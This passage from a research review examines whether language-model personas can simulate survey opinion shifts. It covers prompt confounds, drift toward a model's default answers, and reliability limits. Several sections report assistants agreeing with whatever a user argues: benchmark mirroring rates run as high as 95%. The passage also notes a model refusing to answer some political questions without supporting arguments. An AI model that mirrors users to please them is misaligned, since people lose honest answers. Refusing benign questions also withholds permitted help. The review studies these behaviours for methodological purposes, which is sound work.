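| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| They have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Average as published | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with the last statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

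The correction lowers the ratio of Gemini's shift to the human shift from 6.5 to about two, but it does not remove GPT-5.1's reversal. The ratios for Claude and Llama would also fall to about two if the correction changes their averages as little as it changes Gemini's.

Wali and Tayyab emphasise that the difference between the two models disappeared in the control condition, where the briefing was irrelevant. But that briefing, which was about pasta, made both models' personas 0.75 points less hostile to political opponents. It should have had no such effect, so both models failed even without any policy text. This drift accounts for more than half of Gemini's shift. The policy text added −0.61, very close to the corrected human shift of −0.62. The match may be a coincidence, since real participants had no irrelevant briefing for comparison and the −0.75 contains the same sign error. Subtracting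 the drift makes GPT-5.1's failure worse, because the policy text then accounts for a shift of 1.25 points towards hostility.

The statements may also have been ambiguous to the model. Real participants could tell from the survey who "those people" were. The prompt template contains only the question, the scale and the persona, so the model may have had to guess, and a briefing about party politics could have changed its guess. The 200 Independents have no single opposing party, and GPT-5.1's reversal was largest for them (+0.69, versus +0.37 for Democrats and +0.41 for Republicans).

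A follow-up experiment supports this suspicion. When the statements named the opposing party, the shift for Gemini's Democratic and Republican personas shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34, a change larger than the whole human shift. The experiment also asked personas about their own party. GPT-5.1's personas became less critical of it (−1.09) and Gemini's became more critical (+0.42). The real participants were not asked these versions, so it is unclear which model was wrong.

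Wali and Tayyab attribute the failures to what they call self-sycophancy, in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1's stereotype would be that partisans dislike the other party, and Gemini's that they favour their own. The explanation fits the finding that GPT-5.1's simulated Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, which a simple bias towards one party would not explain.

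Other results fit the stereotype explanation less well. GPT-5.1's personas were milder than real people on all four hostile statements before the briefing, so the briefing would have to have activated the stereotype. Swapping the party labels of Gemini's personas changed their shift by only 0.13 to 0.38 points, and every combination of label and demographics moved by −1.5 to −1.9. Most of Gemini's movement was therefore common to all the personas and can't come from a stereotype of any one party. Gemini's personas also viewed their own party more harshly after the briefing, which is odd if the model was simulating favouritism. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that their evidence can't distinguish a stereotype from other associations learned in training.

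The comparison is also uneven because real participants took part in the whole deliberative event, while the personas in the main test only read the briefing. The briefing alone might have moved people less, or in a different direction. When the personas also read responses from simulated participants, GPT-5.1's shift fell to +0.17, closer to the published human figure, but Gemini's grew to 18 times that figure.

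The failures were less consistent on other subjects. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on 4 of the 5 statements about the other party but on only 12 of 47 policy questions, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepSeek's rigidity also seems limited to certain questions. Its answers moved by less than one point 97% of the time on the statements about the other party, but only 56% of the time on policy.

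### Small individual shifts and large average shifts

Pohl and colleagues found that individual simulated people changed their opinions less than real people did, whereas Wali and Tayyab found that most of their models overshot the real average change. The two findings are compatible because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but not when only the size of each person's shift is measured.

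Real participants in America in One Room moved a great deal. On the statements about the other party, individual shifts averaged 2.09 points in size, but they mostly cancelled out, so the published average shift was only −0.21. For example, if 55 of 100 people move by −2 and 45 by +2, the average size of a shift is 2, but the average shift is −0.2. If 70 of 100 simulated personas move by −2 and the rest don't move, the average size is only 1.4, but the average shift is −1.4. The personas move less individually than the real people, but their average shift is seven times as large because all their shifts are in the same direction.

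The prompts probably explain much of the rest. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the prompt stated each person's real first answer, so the model only had to decide whether to move one or two steps from it. In Wali and Tayyab's experiment, the model invented both answers from the same demographic description, with nothing tying the second to the first. The shift is then the difference between two guesses about a type of person, and anything that changes the second guess moves thousands of answers at once. The Korean experiments showed that simply restating a persona's position can almost eliminate movement.

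Wali and Tayyab left out the first answer because real participants didn't see theirs before answering again. But people can keep the same opinions without seeing their earlier answers, whereas a persona made of 13 attributes has no such opinions to return to. Leaving out the first answer therefore makes the two situations quite different, even though the procedures look alike.

This explanation is still an inference, because the two experiments used different topics, scales and models, and neither compared the two kinds of prompt in a way that would show how the average shift changes. Rerunning the America in One Room simulation with each participant's real first answer in the prompt would test it. The results should include the score of a baseline that predicts no change, because knowing the first answer makes the second much easier to predict.

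### Predicting the average effect of a message

A campaign wants to know how much a message will raise average support, and usually doesn't need to know which individuals will change their minds. Researchers call that increase the average treatment effect, and estimate it by showing the message to a randomly chosen part of a sample and comparing their answers with those of the rest.

Early results were encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments with 476 effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as strongly as human forecasts did. The version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330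 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memorization can't explain it.

However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, an error that correlation doesn't measure. A campaign that relied on these predictions would still tend to choose the right message, but would overestimate its effect.

Choosing among similar messages is also harder than predicting effects across many different experiments. In 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments side by side, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though they were comparable to those of expert forecasters. Predictions of interactions, such as a message persuading renters but not business owners, may be worse still. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer* of work by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in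 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

#### Realistic answers and accurate effects

It would be convenient if a simulation that reproduced people's ordinary answers could also be trusted to predict the effect of a message. A simple model, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) attributes to Perkowski, shows why this need not be so:

simulated effect = real effect + (bias with the message − bias without it)

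If a simulation understates support by 10 points both with and without the message, the errors cancel and the estimated effect of the message is correct. If it overstates support by 2 points without the message and understates it by 2 with the message, both sets of answers look realistic, but the estimated effect is 4 points too low, so a message that really adds 3 points would be predicted to lose 1.

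The errors cancel only if they are the same in both conditions. Wali and Tayyab make a similar assumption when they argue that calculating a shift removes any error in the starting position. But on the statement about believing untrue things, GPT-5.1's personas started at 4.5 and real people at 7.7. The scale ends at 10, so the personas had far more room to become hostile.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Li and Ji used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and an environmental action, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

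The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as those of two standard regression models (23 to 24). But their estimates of the average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' (4.3 to 4.4). The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to real answers, so comparing different prompts for the same language model is more informative. Adding examples of answers from similar respondents made individual predictions more accurate, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, the error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

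A second prompt asked the models to work through a psychological theory linking values, beliefs and norms. It reduced the error in predicted effects in 8 of the 9 combinations but had mixed results for individual answers. A researcher who could check only against survey answers would therefore have chosen the worse prompt for predicting effects. The same concern applies to *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, in which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers from 210 experiments. The training brought the best model's answers in unseen studies 36% closer to the human distributions, but that doesn't show that the predicted effects improved as much.

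Li and Ji also edited three of the climate messages to paraphrase them, weaken them or reverse their argument. The estimated effects on attitudes generally changed in line with the content. For example, reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered the estimated effect on belief by 4.5 points. The effects on action showed no clear pattern. The models seem to have predicted behaviour partly from attitudes. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among real people, but at 0.39 in GPT's ordinary simulations and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt.

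Giving the model far more information about each person doesn't necessarily make its simulated effects accurate. Toubia and colleagues' dataset contains randomised experiments and answers to more than 500 questions per person, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reconstructs 12 comparisons from it to test simulated effects against human ones. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used a related study of the same kind of simulated people. It gave GPT-5.4 each person's full profile, about 127,000 characters, and tested whether people choose organ donation or green energy more often when they have to opt out rather than opt in. The simulated effects were −0.28 and −0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper describes as substantially biased.

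#### Motivated reasoning

People sometimes judge an argument by whether it suits their side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total and varied whether people learned their party's position, how polarised the issue seemed, or whether they would have to justify their answers. In one, telling participants they would have to justify their party affiliation made them agree with their party more.

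The models did not reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare average human and simulated opinions, or changes in opinion, across the conditions of each experiment. Tau averaged between −0.08 and 0.42, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the first experiment but −0.26 on the third, so success on one experiment did not reliably predict success on another.

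The models' opinions also followed their own judgments of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the two experiments that measured both, the correlation across conditions was 0.79 and 0.90 for people, and 0.67 and 0.66 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which came closest overall. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons. The number of missing answers often depended on what information the prompt contained, so dropping them could make a message look more or less persuasive than it was.

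The main test is harsh because the prompts did not describe a person. A model with no assigned party has no side to favour, so its failure to reason like a partisan is hardly surprising. Pate and colleagues added demographic personas to one of the four experiments and still found no match. This makes the result more convincing, but a fair test would assign a party in all four experiments and use newer models.

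#### Forecasting without simulated people

A researcher who wants only the average effect can also skip the personas and ask a model to predict it directly. Vivalt (2026) did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, using the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments. The models received the plans without the results, which were released only after the models' training data ended.

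Across 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The table shows the mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors.

| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
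| No effect | 0.040 |

The forecasts were also close to the right size. According to a line fitted through GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and the real results, a predicted difference of 10 points between two programmes corresponded to a real difference of about 8.6 points on average. The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty, with wider ranges for the effects they predicted less accurately.

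These results are much better than those from simulated respondents, but the two kinds of study are not directly comparable. Economic programmes differ from political arguments, and Vivalt used newer models than most of the simulations did. A campaign could compare the two methods itself by asking the same model for a direct forecast and for simulated answers, then testing a few of its messages on real people to see which method comes closer to their responses.

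## Why simulated answers move when they should not

Three causes could explain most of the unwanted movement in simulated opinions. When an argument is added to the prompt, the model may start simulating a different person, move towards its own usual answer, or agree with any claim in the prompt. All three can produce the same shift, but they need different remedies, and better models will probably not remove all of them.

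### When the model imagines a different person

A persona prompt gives a few facts about a person, and the model has to assume the rest. The prompt for the Ohio woman leaves out whether she has ever worked for the minimum wage. If an argument about low pay makes the model assume that she has, the model is simulating a different woman after the argument than it was before.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that changing a grocery product's price in a simulation also changed other details of the situation. They set 40 products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. GPT-4o mini played a customer looking at the product in a shop. When they asked it to fill in other details, higher prices led to answers in which the customer had paid more last time, a rival brand cost more, and the product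 had longer until its expiry date. In a real experiment, changing the price would not change any of these details.

Gui and Toubia then asked the simulated customers and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product. The share of real people who would buy fell as the price rose, but the share of simulated customers rose at first and then fell, even with the price of zero excluded. Perhaps a very low price suggested that the food was about to expire.

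The same thing can happen with opinions. Let u stand for everything about a person that the prompt leaves out. To measure the effect of an argument, a tester wants to average over the same circumstances with and without it:

answer given the argument = sum over u of answer(argument, u) × P(u | persona)

The model reads the argument before it settles these circumstances, so it averages over a different mix:

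simulated answer = sum over u of answer(argument, u) × P(u | persona, argument)

Suppose some of the women who fit the Ohio description belong to households that have recently lived on low wages, and the rest do not. The argument about food assistance raises support for the $15 minimum wage by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| Household | Support without the argument | Support with it | Share the model imagines without the argument | Share it imagines with it |
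|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has lived on low wages | 50% | 55% | 25% | 60% |
| Has not | 10% | 15% | 75% | 40% |

Without the argument, support is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%. If the mix of households stays the same, the argument raises support to 25%. With the new mix, support is 0.60 × 55% + 0.40 × 15%, or 39%. The simulation therefore shows an effect of 19 points, 14 of which come from the change in the mix of households among the simulated women.

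The error can also go the other way. If the model treats the argument as something people say to opponents of the increase, it might simulate a population with only 10% low-wage households. Support would then be 19%, slightly lower than before, and a tester would record a reversal even though the argument persuades people in both groups.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) assumes that random assignment holds by construction in a simulated sample. Random assignment does balance everything the prompt states about a person, but it can't balance facts that the model assumes only after reading the argument.

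### Asking about facts the argument cannot change

A tester can detect this problem by asking about something settled before the person read the argument. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, used several with six models. The personas were defined only by age and sex. Each one read a statement either in favour of strict border security or about immigrants' contribution to the economy, then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked for the persona's race, citizenship, party and ideology, and its views on five other issues.

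These answers differed substantially between the two statements. Lin and colleagues measured this difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the Ohio example, the share of low-wage households rises from 25% to 60%, so the distance is (0.35 + 0.35) / 2, or 0.35. With 30 answers per condition, as in most of their tests, noise alone would produce an average distance of about 0.09 for this question.

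Some of the control questions are safer than others. One asks whether dealing with terrorism should be a high priority, and a real person's answer to that might change too after reading the statement about border security, which mentions national security. The question about race is a safer control because reading about immigration doesn't change a person's race.

### Adding the missing details

The obvious remedy is to state the missing facts, which Lin and colleagues do in several rounds. They ask each persona a few questions after each statement, pick one set of answers at random, and add it to the persona prompt for both conditions. They then rerun the experiment with the longer prompt.

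In the Ohio example, half of the answers would come from women who had read the argument, so 42.5% of the personas would get a low-wage household. Support would be 27% without the argument and 32% with it. The 5-point effect would be correct, but both levels would be 7 points too high. Lin and colleagues saw the overall mix of simulated people change in this way for some characteristics.

The gap between conditions depends heavily on which facts a tester adds. In the immigration experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first widened the gap in several models, while adding religion or questions about immigration and government tended to narrow it. The estimated effects changed in the early rounds and then settled. However, Lin and colleagues didn't compare these estimates with real people's answers, so we know only that the two simulated groups became more alike.

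Adding a fact to the prompt can also give that fact too much influence on the answer. When Gui and Toubia stated that a rival brand cost $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost that much or less and refused it if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, and some will pay extra for the brand they like.

Gui and Toubia measured this trade-off using a second set of human answers to the same pricing questions. They added facts about each person to the prompt, one group of facts at a time, and calculated the error as the average gap between the simulated and real probabilities of buying.

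| Facts in the persona prompt | Number of facts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus how freely the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Plus impatience and risk aversion | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus loss aversion, financial literacy and numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| Plus shopping attitudes, environmental attitudes and personality | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one highly relevant fact more than halved the error, but adding 15 more undid most of that improvement. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gave too much weight to traits that hardly matter when people buy groceries. They added the facts in only one order, so the number of facts may matter less than which ones they added. For the Ohio woman, one sentence about her work history would probably help more than a full personality profile.

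### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer to reveal the experimental design instead. In their revised prompt, they tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the others. The price then carries no information about the shop. For an opinion test, the prompt could state that a survey showed the argument to a randomly chosen half of its respondents. The fact that the Ohio woman read it would then carry no information about her.

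This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.532 to 0.397. That is still poor, since always predicting a 50% chance of buying would never give an error above 0.5. Training the model on the human answers helped far more. Its error on product types left out of training was 0.134 without the experimental design and 0.113 when both the training and test prompts included it.

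The design information was most useful when the training data also included irrelevant records of Amazon purchases. The error then rose to 0.233 without the design information, but was only 0.120 when both training and testing included it, presumably because the model could tell which data came from an experiment.

The comparison is flawed because the revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what a customer will do. In the forum experiment described earlier, a similar switch from participant to observer was enough to lower the predicted rate of persuasion. A fairer test would include an expert who isn't told about the design.

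Gui and Toubia also argue, with a proof, that better models can't solve the problem. The same prompt can be read as two questions: what the customer does when an experimenter sets the price, and what the customer does when the price happens to be that high. The answers differ, so no model can get both right from the same prompt. The logic is sound but less discouraging than it looks, because researchers who run simulated experiments nearly always mean the first question, and a model could learn to assume that.

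Revealing the design can also distort the answers. Experimenters usually hide their hypothesis from participants, because people who know it may behave as they think the researcher wants. Gui and Toubia partly avoid this by telling the model that the customer doesn't know the design. But the design is still in the prompt, so the model may predict the effect that such studies usually report. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models on classic psychology experiments and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A simulation that depends on such recognition may be repeating published results, and would be little help with a new campaign message.

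### The pull of the model's usual answer

A model also has a default position, the answer it gives when the prompt describes nobody in particular, and personas may drift towards it. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). Using mainly a version of GPT-3.5, they created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They described a third participant only as an American. After each round, every participant privately rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10.

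The third participant's rating hardly moved, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards it. On every topic except immigration, that rating started close to the Democrats', so the Republicans moved most. The partisans' ratings still drifted when the researchers removed the third participant. Even two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate, whereas groups of like-minded voters became more polarised in a comparable British study that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

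To test whether the model's default views cause the drift, the researchers changed those views. They had a Republican persona answer 100 general political questions 20 times each, and trained the small model Mistral 7B on the answers. Before training, the default participant's rating of racism at the end of the debate was 8.4. After training at increasing strengths, it was between 5.1 and 1.9. When the original personas debated again with their descriptions unchanged, both parties' ratings also moved in the Republican direction.

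This is good causal evidence, because only the model changed. It doesn't completely isolate the default, since training on Republican answers could also alter how the model plays a Democrat. The default also doesn't explain everything that happens in simulated debates. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that interaction within like-minded groups also shifted attitudes.

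The stability of a model's default position depends on the topic. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 models 19 statements about economic policy, each presented alone, with a supporting argument and with an opposing one. They called a position stable if it stayed the same in all three cases. Left-leaning models were stable 48% of the time and right-leaning models 58%. A model's overall leaning did not reliably predict its position on a single topic, as left-leaning models took the right-wing position on 27.6% of topics.

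Kabir and colleagues then told the models to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. If a model had a stable position on a topic, the instruction rarely made it hold the opposite one just as firmly. Llama 2 13B was the most extreme case, with no such reversal on 95% of topics. A persona is therefore likely to be least convincing when its assigned view contradicts the model's own stable position. But the personas were short instructions and the models were small or old, so a detailed description and a current model might do better.

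Models' default answers also often change substantially when the prompt contains arguments. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models about up to 107 contested issues, using neutral questions and no persona. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers favoured one side. When the prompt contained only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, Llama 3.1 405B judged the law negatively every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of negative judgments to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument moved the answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue.

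Occasionally the answers moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 12.2 points more favourable to a TikTok ban when it was given only arguments against one. Many of these shifts came from Claude Opus 4, which often refused to answer without arguments but stopped refusing when given some, even balanced ones. A tester who drops refusals before calculating a shift would compare two different sets of answers.

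A pull towards the default can explain why personas drift during a long discussion that adds no new information, but it does not explain well a swing of more than 90 points after one added argument.

### Agreement with whatever the prompt asserts

Chat models learn partly from people's approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. The resulting habit of agreeing with the user is called sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) separates two forms, agreeing with what the user says and adopting the user's point of view. A simulation needs something like the second, because the model has to answer from the persona's point of view. Agreeing with what the user says is harmful when the model treats an argument in the prompt as the user's opinion and has the persona agree with it.

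Some agreement is realistic, because survey respondents tend to endorse whatever statement they are given. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Models without a persona seem to go much further. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions gave answers that matched the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, though it would have given some of those answers anyway.

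A better test has users argue both sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* does this with llm-bias-bench, a benchmark that covers 13 assistants and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model plays a user who agrees with a claim, disagrees with it or is undecided, and talks to the assistant for five turns. The assistant isn't given a persona, so its answers can't be due to one. The assistant counts as mirroring the user if it ends up agreeing with both the user who supports the claim and the user who opposes it, in separate conversations.

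In half of the conversations the user asks for the assistant's opinion, and in the rest the user only argues. The table shows the share of topics on which the assistant mirrored the user.

| Assistant | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
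| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% |

The paper describes mirroring as two to three times as common when the user argues, but by the medians it is only 1.6 times as common. The averages also combine assistants that behave very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never mirrored the user, while Llama 4 Maverick nearly always did when the user argued.

These figures probably overstate sycophancy. The users presented real arguments for five turns, so an assistant could have changed sides because the arguments were good. The judge also counted conceding the user's points as agreement. But good arguments can't explain why the repetitive script that Moore and colleagues used moved ordinary prompted personas further than GPT-5 did.

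Giving a model a persona changes how sycophantic it is. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, which may be realistic, since agreeable people probably do give in more often. But most of the models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one, apparently because the persona gives the model a position to stay consistent with. Results from assistants without a persona, including those in the table, may therefore overstate sycophancy in simulations.

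A tendency to agree with any statement may also explain some of the instability that Kabir and colleagues attribute to weak positions. Their opposing prompts negate the original statement and add an argument phrased as a rhetorical question. A model that agreed with every statement would support both the original and its negation, so it would count as unstable even if it ignored the arguments. Also testing the negated statement without an argument would show how often this happens.

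### Telling the causes apart

A tester can tell many of these causes apart by using personas on both sides of an issue and arguments in both directions. The figures below are invented and use the five-point scale.

| Persona | Starting position | Shift after argument for | Shift after argument against | Drift | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio woman | 2.5 | +0.70 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0.40 |
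| Chicago renter | 4.1 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

As before, the drift is half the sum of the two shifts, and the response is half their difference. Here the drift falls by 0.40 as the starting position rises by 1.6, or 0.25 per point, so the drift would be zero for a persona that starts at 3.7. If the model also answers about 3.7 when the prompt describes no persona, the drift is probably caused by a pull toward that default answer. A real test needs dozens of personas, because a straight line fits any two points. Like the Martingale Score, it also needs a second measurement of each starting position to correct for noise.

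The response of 0.40 could come from persuasion, a tendency to agree with the prompt, or a change in the person being simulated. To check for agreement, the tester replaces each argument with a bare assertion, such as "The minimum wage should be $15." If the response is still 0.30, the reasons in the argument contributed little. To check whether the simulated person changed, the tester asks about the person's work history with and without the argument. If the answers differ, the tester can add the work history to the persona prompt and see how much of the response remains.

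These checks overlap, so the tester shouldn't simply subtract one result from another. For example, a bare assertion can also change who the model simulates. The stereotype explanation for GPT-5.1's reversal raises a similar problem, because a briefing about party politics could make the model simulate a more typical partisan.

### What better models could fix

Agreement with the prompt looks the easiest to fix. The assistants in llm-bias-bench were all in use at about the same time, yet their mirroring rates under argument ranged from 8% to 95%, so developers' training choices evidently matter a lot. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger models were less sycophantic, but training models to be helpful assistants increased sycophancy.

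Personas drift toward the default partly because of the model and partly because of the prompt. Taubenfeld and colleagues moved the default by retraining the model, but that only changes where personas drift. In the Korean experiments, adding a line that stated the persona's current position nearly stopped the drift without changing the model.

Missing information is mostly a problem with the prompt, since even a perfect model can't know whether this particular Ohio woman has lived on low wages. Lin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might even do worse, because it is better at guessing who would be likely to encounter a given argument. Their evidence is mixed. In an experiment about film recommendations, the imagined person changed least with the two smallest and oldest models, but in the immigration survey the imagined person changed most with the smallest model. The safest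 course is to state the few facts that matter most for the question and explain that the people who read the argument were chosen at random.

Removing a model's tendency to agree with the user can also go too far. On about a fifth of the topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 opposed whichever side the user argued for. In a simulated person, that would look like backfire, which is rare in real people.

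## What the test results say about reliability and use

Suppose the campaign's stability tests show that rewording the prompts changes many of the simulated answers about the $15 minimum wage. The campaign then has to decide whether to discard all the simulated answers.

The case for discarding simulated opinions comes from earlier research on models' own opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined the use of multiple-choice questionnaires to measure models' political views. The models answered differently when the prompt was paraphrased, when it forced them to pick an option in a different way or didn't force them at all, and when they could reply in their own words. Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to limit their claims to the setting they had tested.

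The same reasoning applies to personas. If an arbitrary choice of wording decides whether the simulated Ohio woman supports the increase, a single answer is poor evidence about real women like her. An average over many wordings could still be useful. However, a simulation that gave steadier answers might not be more accurate.

### How unreliability limits accuracy

Classical test theory treats each answer as the sum of a stable part and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between respondents that comes from the stable part, and it limits how well the answers can match the truth:

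correlation with the truth = correlation of the stable part with the truth × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the reliability. In Lin's example, a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to 0.63. If 500 personas answer under two equivalent wordings and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.40, neither set can correlate with real people's positions at more than 0.63.

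Real answers contain errors too, which lowers the limit further. Park and colleagues' participants answered twice, two weeks apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. The simulated answers could therefore correlate with one set of real answers at no more than √(0.40 × 0.76), or 0.55.

These limits apply to answers from one wording. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the answers from five such wordings raises the reliability to 0.77 and the first limit from 0.63 to 0.88. Instability is therefore a strong reason to distrust a single answer, but less of a reason to distrust the average.

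The calculation assumes that the errors are random and unrelated between wordings. If both wordings trigger the same mistaken stereotype, the mistake counts as part of the stable score, and the limit is too high. The limit also applies only to how personas rank. A wording that raises every answer by one point leaves the correlation between wordings at 1 but greatly changes the estimate of public support.

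Reliability also depends on how much the personas in the sample differ from each other. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.60 between personas, 0.10 for persona-by-wording effects and 0.20 for run-to-run noise, so reliability was 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. If the campaign simulates only Republican women in Ohio, the variance between personas might fall to 0.10. Reliability would then be 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, even though the other two variances are unchanged.

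### Stable and wrong

High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because repeating a measurement reveals only random error. Lin compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives the same maximum reading every time.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) provides the clearest case. It used questionnaires that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed on their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their own performance. The study had 37 models answer the same 68 questions as if they were each of 100 of these employees, based on a profile with details such as age, role and sector.

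The simulated employees were very consistent. When the researchers ran 30 profiles 20 times each, the median reliability across 31 models was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people. When the researchers changed one fact in a profile, the answers shifted by about as much as real people's answers differed. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly.

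Despite this, the simulated answers poorly reproduced the relationships among the real answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested it on employees whose data they had set aside. The regression explained 28% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.28) when it was fitted to real employees. When it was fitted to simulated employees, its average R² was −0.14, which means its predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone.

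The negative R² may exaggerate the problem. Simulated answers were on average 0.49 scale points lower than real ones, and an error in the overall level reduces R² even when the relationships are right. For example, predicting half a standard deviation too low for everyone lowers R² by 0.25. Four of the 37 models matched the regression fitted to real people, but the model that scored highest overall for similarity to the human data was not one of them (its R² was −0.24).

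The simulations also produced effects that the human data didn't show. Among real employees, attitudes to change were linked to performance partly through engagement, with an indirect effect of 0.16. Nearly all the models got the direction right, but their median effect was 0.42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven other indirect effects that were not significant among the real employees. Four were significant in the models' pooled answers. Some of these four could be real effects too small to detect in 263 people, but individual models typically produced two significant effects with only about 100 simulated employees each.

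*Tastes without distinction* (2026), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, used three models from early 2025 to simulate each of 9,249 participants in a US arts survey 60 times. The 554,940 simulated respondents liked too many kinds of music, and the relationships between their tastes were badly distorted. More repetition would not have corrected this, because 60 answers per person already remove most of the random error, and repetition does not reduce systematic error.

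### Three readings of an unstable answer

An answer may change for different reasons. The model may have a reasonable estimate of the Ohio woman's view but express it with some random variation. The description may fit many women who disagree with one another, in which case the answer should vary. Or the model may have no usable information about such women's views, so the answer depends on the wording. These explanations resemble those in the dispute between Converse and his critics about people's own answers, but real Ohio women may have firm views on a question even if the model represents none.

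The figures below are invented to show what each interpretation predicts. The tester collects many answers to each of four wordings of the question and records the percentage in favour of the $15 minimum wage, then repeats this after adding that the woman earned the minimum wage until last year.

| Reading | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Average with the added fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
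| Noise around an estimate | 14 | 27 | 17 | 22 | 20 | 35 |
| Many different people | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| No attitude represented | 5 | 70 | 20 | 45 | 35 | 36 |

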